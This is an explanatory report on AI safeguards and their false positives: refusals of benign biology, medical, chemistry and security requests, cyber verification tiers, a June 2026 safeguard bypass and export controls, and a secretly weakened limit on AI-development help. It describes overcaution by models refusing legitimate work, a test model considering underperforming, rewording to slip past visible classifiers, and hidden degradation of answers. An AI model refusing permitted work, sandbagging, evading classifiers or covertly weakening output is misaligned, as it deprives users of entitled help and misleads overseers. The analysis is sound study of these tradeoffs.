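Weidener and colleagues argue that most refusals by Anthropic's Claude models came from a filter outside the model. They cite the fact that 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals (99.8%) received the same label, "safety policy". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers automatically gave that label to any response marked as filtered content, without asking the AI judges for a reason.

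Better evidence comes from an experiment with the standing instructions that a company can give a model. The researchers tested 36 of the prompts under four sets of instructions, ranging from none at all to an order to refuse anything doubtful. Amazon's Nova Pro refused nothing under three of them and 86.7% of prompts under the strictest. Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94.4% and 100% under all four. A filter that is largely unaffected by the instructions would be expected to produce this pattern, although a model with very firm training might behave the same way. Anthropic's service also marked most of its refusals in this experiment as filtered content, which is more direct evidence of a filter.

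One of the four sets of instructions described the user as a qualified biomedical researcher doing approved work. With those instructions, Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of benign prompts, compared with 41.7% in the main test. The sample was small, with 12 benign prompts sent five times each, but the result suggests that stating their credentials may not help researchers avoid refusals.

Wintermute and colleagues used the error messages that each provider returns to count blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. Since only 60% of the tasks reached the model, it refused about 7% of those it received. Provider filters caused most refusals in the majority of combinations.

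The split is less certain for Claude because the researchers counted every response marked "refusal" as a filter block, although the model's own refusals can carry the same mark. LatchBio also acknowledged in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that the test couldn't isolate how well the classifiers themselves performed.

#### Giving an added filter the right credit

Companies that build on another developer's model sometimes add a filter of their own. If the complete system refuses risky requests and answers harmless ones, it is tempting to credit the new filter, even when the original provider did all the work. Mahato avoids this mistake by recording the provider's refusals first and giving the added filter credit only for what it changes:

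J of the whole system = J from the provider's refusals + change due to the added filter

Mahato tested this on Opus 4.5 with the protein-design prompts. Anthropic's side refused all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 benign ones, so its J was 100% − 44.7%, or 55.3 percentage points. Adding a simple filter that looked for features such as numbered steps changed nothing. Adding an AI moderator based on Gemini lowered J by about four points, because it returned malformed output for two more benign prompts. The study's rules treated this as an error, so Mahato had to count the prompts as blocked even though the moderator hadn't classified them as dangerous.

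Looking only at the final answers would credit the simple filter with a J of 55.3 points, although it had contributed nothing. Anthropic's side had already refused every dual-use prompt, so the filter had nothing left to catch, and the experiment doesn't show that it was useless.

Mahato then used 104 new pairs of harmless and harmful questions from Kumar's *BioCalibrate*. The provider refused 31 of the harmless questions and 92 of the harmful ones. The simple filter caught three more harmful questions without blocking any more harmless ones. The Gemini moderator blocked 11 more harmless questions but no more harmful ones. Both systems blocked far more than 20% of the harmless questions, the limit Mahato had set.

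A filter that a company adds to a provider's model can't reduce the number of harmless requests that the provider refuses. In a test with another set of legitimate biology questions, Anthropic refused 33.1% of those sent to Opus 4.8 and 32.0% of those sent to Sonnet 4.6, while Google and OpenAI refused none of those sent to Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini. A company using either Claude model therefore couldn't keep wrongful refusals of such questions below 20%, however good its own filter was.

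These results have several limits. Independent experts hadn't confirmed the labels in BioCalibrate, and human review of the other set of legitimate questions was still pending. Mahato planned to repeat the experiment with another provider, but the chosen model was unavailable. The method also can't distinguish blocks by Anthropic's classifiers from Claude's own refusals, because both act before the added filter.

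#### A filter that blocked few harmless questions

Filters don't always cause many wrongful refusals. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the spring of 2026 and again on 2 July. None of its refusals came from a provider filter in the first test, but nearly all did in the second. The share of risky questions it refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

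This is encouraging, but the harmless questions were fairly easy to recognise as harmless, and the same filter might block more requests for detailed laboratory procedures. Such results also go out of date quickly. In repeated tests over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the risky questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

### Medical questions on Fable 5

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 before Anthropic's August 2026 update. The study asked each question in eight medical collections once and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. It also tested Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, none of which refused more than 0.4% of any collection of standard text questions.

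| Collection | Type of question | Number of questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Findings in research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist medical exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
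| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD | X-rays and other scans | 179 | 0% |
| SLAKE | X-rays and other scans | 250 | 0% |

Of the 305 text questions from MedXpertQA that were refused, the model returned nothing for 266. For the other 39, it wrote substantial medical reasoning before the response was blocked. This fits a system that checks both the request and the answer as the model writes it.

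#### Accuracy when Fable 5 answered

If refusals count as errors, Fable 5 got 79.7% of the licensing questions right, the lowest score of the four models. Of the questions it answered, it got 96.6% right, slightly better than GPT-5's 96.0% on the full set. Excluding refusals also raised its accuracy from 65.0% to 81.3% on PubMedQA and from 57.7% to 66.1% on the text questions from MedXpertQA, both higher than the other models' scores. Evaluators who didn't track refusals could easily have attributed the low scores to a less capable model instead of a strict filter.

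These comparisons may favor Fable 5, because the other models had to answer every question. This seems unlikely to matter much on the licensing exam, where all three other models correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 questions that Fable 5 refused. On PubMedQA, however, at least 79 of the 200 questions it refused were answered incorrectly by one or more of the other models. Scoring all four models only on the questions Fable 5 answered would give a fairer comparison.

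#### Basic science

Fable 5 refused basic science questions much more often than clinical ones. On MedQA, 92.3% of its refusals were on questions from Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam, which covers subjects such as anatomy, physiology and pharmacology. Together with the share of Step 1 questions among those it answered, this implies that it refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest. The pattern was similar for the specialist questions with images, where basic science made up 62.5% of refusals but only 13.6% of the comparison group.

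Anthropic's biology classifier is a likely explanation for the refusals, because at launch it covered nearly all of biology, not just virus engineering. A question about how a receptor works looks more like biology than a question about which treatment a patient needs does. Okonkwo and colleagues doubted that the classifier was responsible, because the questions had nothing to do with engineering viruses.

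#### Rare diseases

The rare-disease questions list a patient's symptoms and ask for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122, while the other models refused none. Okonkwo and colleagues looked for a cause:

- **Risk of death:** Fable 5 refused every case with a symptom code related to death, but also 98.6% of the others.
- **Wording:** The original prompt told the model that it was assisting a specialist physician. The researchers replaced this with a plain request and tried the 1,115 refused cases again, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them (90.7%).
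- **Length of the symptom list:** In a pilot with 25 cases, they found no significant difference in length between the cases Fable 5 answered on the second attempt and those it still refused.
- **Type of content:** Cases dominated by disease mechanisms and cases dominated by visible symptoms had almost the same refusal rate.

Even for the 104 cases that Fable 5 answered on the second attempt, the new wording may have made little difference. The researchers repeated only the cases it had refused, so it could also have answered some of them by chance if given the original prompt again.

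Refusals tracked the kind of disease most closely. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases from a collection of inherited metabolic disorders, most of them severe childhood diseases, but only 48.8% from a collection in which the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they add up to 1,011 refusals, so they appear to come from the second attempt. The pattern has exceptions. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, Fable 5 answered two and refused one.

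#### Fallback and later versions

Okonkwo and colleagues were surprised that no weaker model answered the refused questions, since Anthropic had described a fallback to Opus 4.8. All 1,945 refusals came back under Fable 5's name, probably because the researchers hadn't configured the fallback. A doctor using Anthropic's app would probably have received an answer from Opus 4.8, which correctly diagnosed 27.4% of the rare-disease cases with its first suggestion.

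The study tested Fable 5 before August, so its rates shouldn't be applied to later versions. If Anthropic's reported 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks had affected all medical questions equally, the refusal rate on the licensing exam would have fallen from 17.4% to about 2.6%. The actual rate could be lower because the update was aimed at medicine and education, but only rerunning the same questions could confirm this.

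The saponin comparison on bede.im, from September 2026, is more recent but consists of a single prompt. Only Opus 5.5 refused it, and a model that refuses this prompt only one time in 20 could have produced the same result. The refusal still cost two cents, half the price of the cheapest complete answer. The other models finished in 3 to 27 minutes.

### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemistry. The most informative error rates still come from Anthropic's own 2025 test of its chemical-weapons classifiers on exam questions. Independent tests have focused mostly on drugs and the synthesis of hazardous compounds, where it is often debatable whether a model should answer.

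An early example is Noever and McKee's *Forbidden Science* (2025), a set of 512 prompts. Of these, 86% concern controlled substances, including some medicines, and the rest concern hazardous industrial chemicals and chemicals useful for recycling plastic. According to Weidener and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the prompts, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them.

The 73% is not a false-positive rate for today's classifiers. The test came out in February 2025, before Anthropic introduced its stricter classifiers, so most of the refusals probably came from the model's own training. Some may also have been correct.

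*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) includes a more systematic test of requests to make particular molecules. Its main set contains 282 molecules: 50 benign compounds, 50 substances banned in sport, 50 poisons, 32 explosives, 50 controlled drugs and 50 chemical-warfare agents. A second set consists mostly of close relatives of controlled drugs. The score is a geometric mean, which multiplies rates together and takes a root, so a model can't score well by refusing everything or answering everything.

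The scoring has the same weakness as the dual-use prompts in protein design. It counts refusals as correct for all five groups of non-benign compounds. But sports authorities ban many ordinary medicines, and a pharmaceutical chemist may have good reasons to ask how to make one. Toxicologists also need some poisons as reference samples. A model could therefore get a high score by refusing legal and useful work.

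*SafeMol* (2026) addresses this problem more directly by measuring refusals on hazardous chemistry questions that its benchmark classes as allowed. Under its instructions to the AI grader, an answer that includes a safety warning but still completes the task doesn't count as a refusal, and neither does a wrong answer. This distinction between refusals and errors matters in chemistry, where a model may attempt the task and get the reaction wrong.

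These tests only partly cover toxicology. Marshall et al. and Wintermute et al. included some toxins, but mainly as biological hazards, so their results don't measure how often a model refuses to help with a pesticide poisoning, a safe exposure limit for factory workers or the side effects of a new drug.

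## Blocks on cybersecurity work and the exemptions for defenders

People who defend software do much of the same work as people who attack it. Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a model to review the code behind its login form. The code copies whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a carefully chosen username could alter the command and expose customers' records. A full review has four steps:

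1. Find the flaw by reading the code.
2. Prove that it is exploitable by triggering it on a test copy of the shop.
3. Write a patch.
4. Trigger the flaw again to check that the patch works.

An attacker also needs steps 1 and 2, and then repeats step 2 on the real shop. The owner can't easily skip step 2, because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless and patching them wastes time. The owner differs from the attacker in having permission to test the shop, which a classifier can't detect from the request.

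A developer could block everything from step 1 onward, which would give the attacker no help but would also keep the owner from learning about the flaw. Blocking from step 2 onward would give the owner a list of probable flaws and patches, but no proof that any of the flaws matter. Allowing all the steps on the test copy but not on the real shop would suit the owner best, but anyone can describe a stranger's website as their own test system.

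### How the classifiers sort requests

Anthropic's cyber blocks are newer than its biology blocks. Runtime's *Cybersecurity AI now lives in gated communities* reported that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was the first model to have them. Anthropic now divides cyber requests into four groups, according to IT Brief: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The classifiers should block the first two for ordinary users. The benign group includes secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to a break-in.

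The system has the same two stages and combined score as Constitutional Classifiers++. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, staff trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, altered some to resemble known ways of evading safeguards, and added attacks generated by automated testers. They gave extra weight to long sessions in which the model works as an agent, since those allow the most abuse. Much legitimate security work also happens in such sessions.

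At launch, Fable 5 blocked everything from step 1 onward. Anthropic relaxed this rule for Opus 5 in July and for Fable 5.1 in September, and both models now search source code for flaws for any user. The table applies the newer rules to the shop.

| Request | Default Claude classifiers | Level of verified access that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a flaw in this source code?" | Allow | None needed |
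| "Patch the flaw you found." | Allow | None needed |
| "Prove that the flaw is exploitable." | Likely to block | Defense Access |
| "Break into my shop's network, as I have authorised." | Block | Red Team Access |
| "Help me extort the shop's owner." | Block | None |

Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. It argues that defenders normally have their own source code and attackers often don't. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, with two large exceptions. Attackers, like everyone else, can read the source code of open-source software, and defenders who study malware or a device bought from another company often have only the compiled program.

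Anthropic's capability tests give a better reason for drawing the line between finding flaws and exploiting them. With safeguards off, Opus 5 made at least some progress on 79.4% of targets in a test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80.0%. Blocking Fable from finding flaws would therefore withhold little that Opus 5 doesn't already offer. But Opus 5 turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. These differences in exploitation probably explain why blocked cyber requests on both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests on Fable go to Opus 5.

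The UK AI Security Institute found Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. Opus 5 took over one of the networks completely in eight of ten attempts. The simulations had no human defenders, but the results suggest that a model that is weak at writing exploits can still be harmful once an attacker is inside a network.

OpenAI's rules depend more explicitly on permission. The policy for its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, prohibits compromising a computer system, and covers dual-use work done with malicious intent or without authorisation. Proving the login flaw is therefore acceptable for the shop's owner but abuse for a stranger, even if both type the same request. A classifier that examines only the text can't apply this rule, so OpenAI has to find out who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's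 approach as a shift from restricting models to verifying people.

A user of OpenAI's models may see a cyber safety message after a block. OpenAI asks approved users to report blocks on clearly defensive work to its support staff, with the exact message and the time. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over after a block, but it has its own cyber classifiers, so a defender can get blocked twice. If that happens, Anthropic suggests on its help page that the defender apply for verified access.

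### Complaints and error rates

At Fable 5's launch, Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Security professionals confirmed this almost immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything tangentially related to security, even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" (SC Media). Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, told CSO that Fable had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

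Matt Suiche, who works at the AI security startup Tolmo, complained to TechCrunch that even a request to "write secure code" caused a switch. He thought the filter was largely based on keywords, but called the problem understandable at such an early stage. AIChief repeated his remarks.

Three experienced people at different organisations described the same problem, which is good evidence that it was common in June, although none of them measured how often it happened. Suiche's explanation is harder to accept, because Anthropic's design uses trained models, not a list of words. Fable 5 also answered all 15 computer security exam questions in the small test on seconds0.pages.dev, and a crude keyword filter would probably have blocked them. A trained classifier can still rely too heavily on vocabulary, especially when the user asks for work on actual code instead of a quiz answer.

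In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz replied to complaints about Fable's blocks by arguing that the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. Anthropic defended its biology blocks in much the same way. The argument is persuasive for a programmer whose work occasionally touches on security. But for someone like Lee, whose whole job is security, Fable offered little that Opus 4.8 didn't, so Mowshowitz was in effect telling him that he was no worse off than before. Mowshowitz also wanted Anthropic to reduce the fallback rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

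The blocks have since become less frequent. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, a figure separate from the 85% cut in biology fallbacks. Some of the drop came from permitting searches of source code. Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more often than Opus 5's because Anthropic gave the more capable model a wider safety margin. On its help page, Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" even though Fable can assist with routine security tasks, and it does not list cybersecurity among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates.

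Anthropic's comparisons of defensive coding sessions support the claim of improvement, but the sessions came from people using Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which already blocked some cybersecurity work. Defenders who were blocked repeatedly may have taken their work elsewhere, so the sample probably contains too little of the work that is hardest to classify.

The model itself can also become stricter. In Anthropic's tests on cyber-related tasks in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

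### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. CyberScoop reported that officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could do this, foreign adversaries could too. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

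Anthropic disputed that the bypass had exposed anything dangerous. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the researchers. Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, Fable 5's answers provided almost no uplift, and there would be almost no reason to stop them under the blocking rule explained earlier.

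Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

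The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the situation a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Programmers got more false positives because of a bypass that, according to Anthropic, had given nobody a new ability. Anthropic had a strong reason to accept this. The blocking rule balances harm to the public against harm to users, but after 12 June even a bypass that did little damage could also make the company lose its best product for weeks. A developer in that position will tend to block more than the public risk justifies. The government may have had unpublished reasons for concern, and a wider margin does make it harder for a small bypass to reach something dangerous.

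As a remedy, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of bypasses, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The June bypass would score low on the first criterion, and a government using the scale might have asked for a fix without closing the service.

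The extra false positives don't seem to have lasted. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives in September than Fable 5 did at launch, before the July classifier existed.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Defenders whose work the default classifiers block can apply for looser ones. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program alongside Opus 4.7 in April and reorganised it into three tiers on 6 October. The details below come from the programme's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

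| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration, description of the work, basic account security | Also a record of security testing, staff background checks and stricter account security | Also authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
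| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers cover Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Before October, the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so the reorganisation gave ordinary security teams direct access to Mythos for the first time. Individuals need a paid plan and a government identity document, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires a login method that resists phishing and no longer allows long-lived access keys.

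Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A company that wants to use Claude for its clients' security needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose at every tier. The programme doesn't change the biology classifiers.

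Approved users still get some false positives. In a September 2026 letter to one applicant, Anthropic's safeguards team said that ransomware development would stay blocked for everyone, but that users could report mistaken blocks on approved work through a form and staff would review each report. Approved users on business accounts can also stay blocked because an administrator usually has to assign the access to particular people before it takes effect.

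The checks can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a block on Opus 4.7 in the morning and approval within three hours. The author thought the block was correct, and had the impression, from a small group, that early approvals went to people with published work and a link to a specific organisation.

### Project Glasswing and Claude Security

Glasswing was much more selective at first. When Anthropic decided in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, it gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system.

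Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members itself and later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Members have since moved to Mythos 5 and its successors. In October, they joined the Specialized Access tier without reapplying. A new organisation that wants the same access now has to go through that tier's review.

Many defenders need only the results of Mythos's work. Claude Security, which is available on Anthropic's Enterprise plans, uses Mythos to scan code the customer owns. It returns a list of flaws and suggested patches, which a person has to approve. The customer never prompts the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that this is much safer than direct access, because an attacker can't steer the model towards building an exploit. For the shop owner, Claude Security would cover steps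 1 and 3 without vetting the owner's security work. It doesn't suit people who investigate break-ins or analyse malware. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and its predecessor

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, earlier in 2026. In April it planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for defensive work with fewer restrictions. SecurityBrief reported that approved users would face fewer interruptions in work such as security education and defensive coding, so OpenAI evidently knew that its default safeguards blocked some of both.

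The programme now belongs to Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking flaws and patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, while Red is open only to organisations. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, intended work, risk and ability to strengthen security more widely. Which models a person can use with fewer refusals depends heavily on the level, as of November 2026:

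| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

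OpenAI therefore does not relax the blocks on its newest general models for an independent researcher with Blue. Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for security, but only for defensive work.

OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place for approved users. When it launched the original programme, it still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. Approved users can test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and can't offer the access to their customers. The relaxed setting is off by default, so approved users may still see the same blocks until they or an administrator turn it on.

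Google takes part in these arrangements mainly as a partner. It joined Glasswing at the start, and its cloud customers can apply through Google for Anthropic's verification programme. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme changes what Gemini blocks. The Google research on cyber probes described earlier is about detecting attacks, not exempting defenders.

### Who is left out

These programmes let AI companies influence which defenders can use the best tools. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Organisations without access may be unable to match the research or products of those with it. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit access and profit from selling it.

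The October changes address part of this. Individuals can now apply for Mythos, and Anthropic names independent researchers, volunteer open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters as suitable applicants. Searching source code needs no approval. But an independent researcher can't join the tier meant for developing exploits. The nearest option is to register a company. A small testing firm normally needs a year of registration and at least two certified testers, but Anthropic may instead accept a recent public credit, in the firm's name, for discovering a flaw. A specialist working alone might qualify that way.

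Researchers outside the United States have a further problem. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible for a tool that can break into networks, but researchers can do little about their country's laws. The US government also takes part in every review for the highest tier.

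Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad. Glasswing's international members show that foreign organisations can qualify, but their access is less secure than that of American ones. In June, a US order cut off defenders in every country at once, and when Mythos 5 first returned, only American organisations could use it.

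## Blocks on AI development and AI safety research

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. The biology and cybersecurity classifiers block some of their work because it contains hazardous material, such as test questions about making a virus more dangerous, just as they would for any other user. Classifiers also block some safety work that involves training AI models, because Anthropic restricts some kinds of AI development on Fable.

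### Research that contains hazardous material

Researchers have to write dangerous questions and judge the answers to find out whether a model is dangerous, and they need thousands of examples of what a classifier should catch to train one. Anthropic used an unrestricted model to write its examples, but an outside researcher who asks Fable for similar ones sends the same text an attacker might send. The block is intended because the rules restrict that text.

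Grading can also cause blocks, even if the grader writes only one-word labels, because the classifiers also check the answers it reads. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to label 100 answers from another model "harmful" or "harmless". The worst answers are the most likely to cause a block. If 20 of the 100 are harmful and 15 of those are blocked, a researcher who discards the blocked answers is left with 5 harmful ones out of 85, so the harmful share appears to be 6% instead of 20%. Automatic fallback would fill the gaps, but a second model, perhaps with different standards, would then grade most of the harmful answers.

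Anthropic's own staff can avoid these problems. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, with the harmlessness safeguards removed, for its expert red-teaming and uplift trials in biology and chemistry. Even that version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, although Anthropic thought this had not significantly affected its conclusions. The company also lists translating safety-evaluation prompts as an example of how staff used Mythos 5 internally.

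There is little public evidence on how often classifiers block outside researchers who do this kind of work. The biology benchmarks described earlier mostly measure refusals of scientific questions. Refusal rates for writing and grading harmful material are probably higher, because the harm is often obvious from the text.

### The hidden limit in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also limited the model's help with what it called frontier LLM development, meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Its examples were:

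- pretraining pipelines, the software for a model's first and largest round of training
- distributed training infrastructure, which splits one training run across many chips
- the design of specialised AI chips

Anthropic said in the system card that it worried about speeding up AI development as a whole. It particularly feared helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally strong safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms. Understanding AI interpreted this as mainly a concern about rivals in China.

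At launch, when Fable 5 detected such a request, it still answered, but Anthropic made the answer less useful without switching to another model or notifying the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original system card, which names three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations, the internal calculations described earlier, to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of extra or existing weights and leaving the rest unchanged.

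The estimate discussed earlier, that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, comes from the same document and was a forecast for the hidden version of the limit. Anthropic replaced the passage when it revised the system card on 11 June, and gave no estimate for the new version.

### The criticism and the reversal

Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several reactions within a day of the launch. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy lent much more credibility to the claim that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who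 had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, and asked why it didn't also use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests. Anthropic announced nearly the same approach on 10 June. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and companies using the model through their own software would receive a reason for the refusal.

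Anthropic apologised and explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to the statement, a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing, while a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly. Anthropic said that hiding the safeguard had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

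This reasoning is plausible. If a visible classifier blocks a request, an attacker can reword it until it gets through, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests to catch the reworded versions. With a hidden limit, the attacker doesn't know when to reword. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined its classifiers. Making the limit visible may therefore have caused it to affect more researchers.

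But a hidden limit makes false positives very hard to count, because users can't report a mistake they don't know about. Anthropic would have had to find the errors itself. The limit might also have worked poorly against its intended targets. A large AI company would test the code it received and could notice that it performed badly, while a graduate student might assume the mistake was their own.

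Willison welcomed the new visibility but still wanted Anthropic to drop the restricted category entirely. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it hadn't fully restored trust.

Anthropic's case for the restriction assumes that Fable would speed up other developers much more than Opus 4.8 does, and that those developers would be less careful. Anthropic hasn't shown publicly how large either effect is. It also gains commercially if competitors slow down, so outsiders have more reason to ask for evidence here than for restrictions on biological weapons work.

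### Why a hidden change is worse for an experiment

A refusal leaves a gap in the data, while a secretly weakened answer adds a wrong data point that looks valid.

Suppose a researcher gives Fable 200 programming tasks to measure how well it can do AI research. At full strength, it would solve 160 of them, or 80%. A safeguard flags 50 of the tasks, 40 of which Fable would have solved.

| | Open refusal | Hidden weakening |
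|---|---|---|
| Solved among the 150 unflagged tasks | 120 | 120 |
| Solved among the 50 flagged tasks | No answer | 20 |
| Success rate the researcher calculates | 120 of 150 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| What the researcher knows about the flagged tasks | That 50 are missing | Nothing |

With open refusals, the researcher can work out how wrong the result might be. Fable's true success rate must lie between 60%, if it would have failed all 50 missing tasks, and 85%, if it would have solved them all. With hidden weakening, the usual 95% margin of error gives a range of about 64% to 76%, which doesn't include the correct answer, and repeating the experiment would make the researcher more confident in the wrong number.

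The error would also be concentrated in one subject. If the flagged tasks all involved distributed training, Fable would appear to solve 40% of them and 80% of everything else, and the researcher might conclude that the model is bad at distributed training. That would be a serious mistake because a central question in safety research is how soon AI systems could automate AI development. Outside tests of Fable would underestimate what the same underlying model could do inside Anthropic.

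Changes to a model's internal calculations can also have side effects. Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. It found no increase in apparent distress with the released version. According to the original system card, quoted on the blog thezvi, Anthropic expected little effect on behaviour apart from weaker help with frontier development. Outsiders couldn't check this because they didn't know which answers the safeguard affected.

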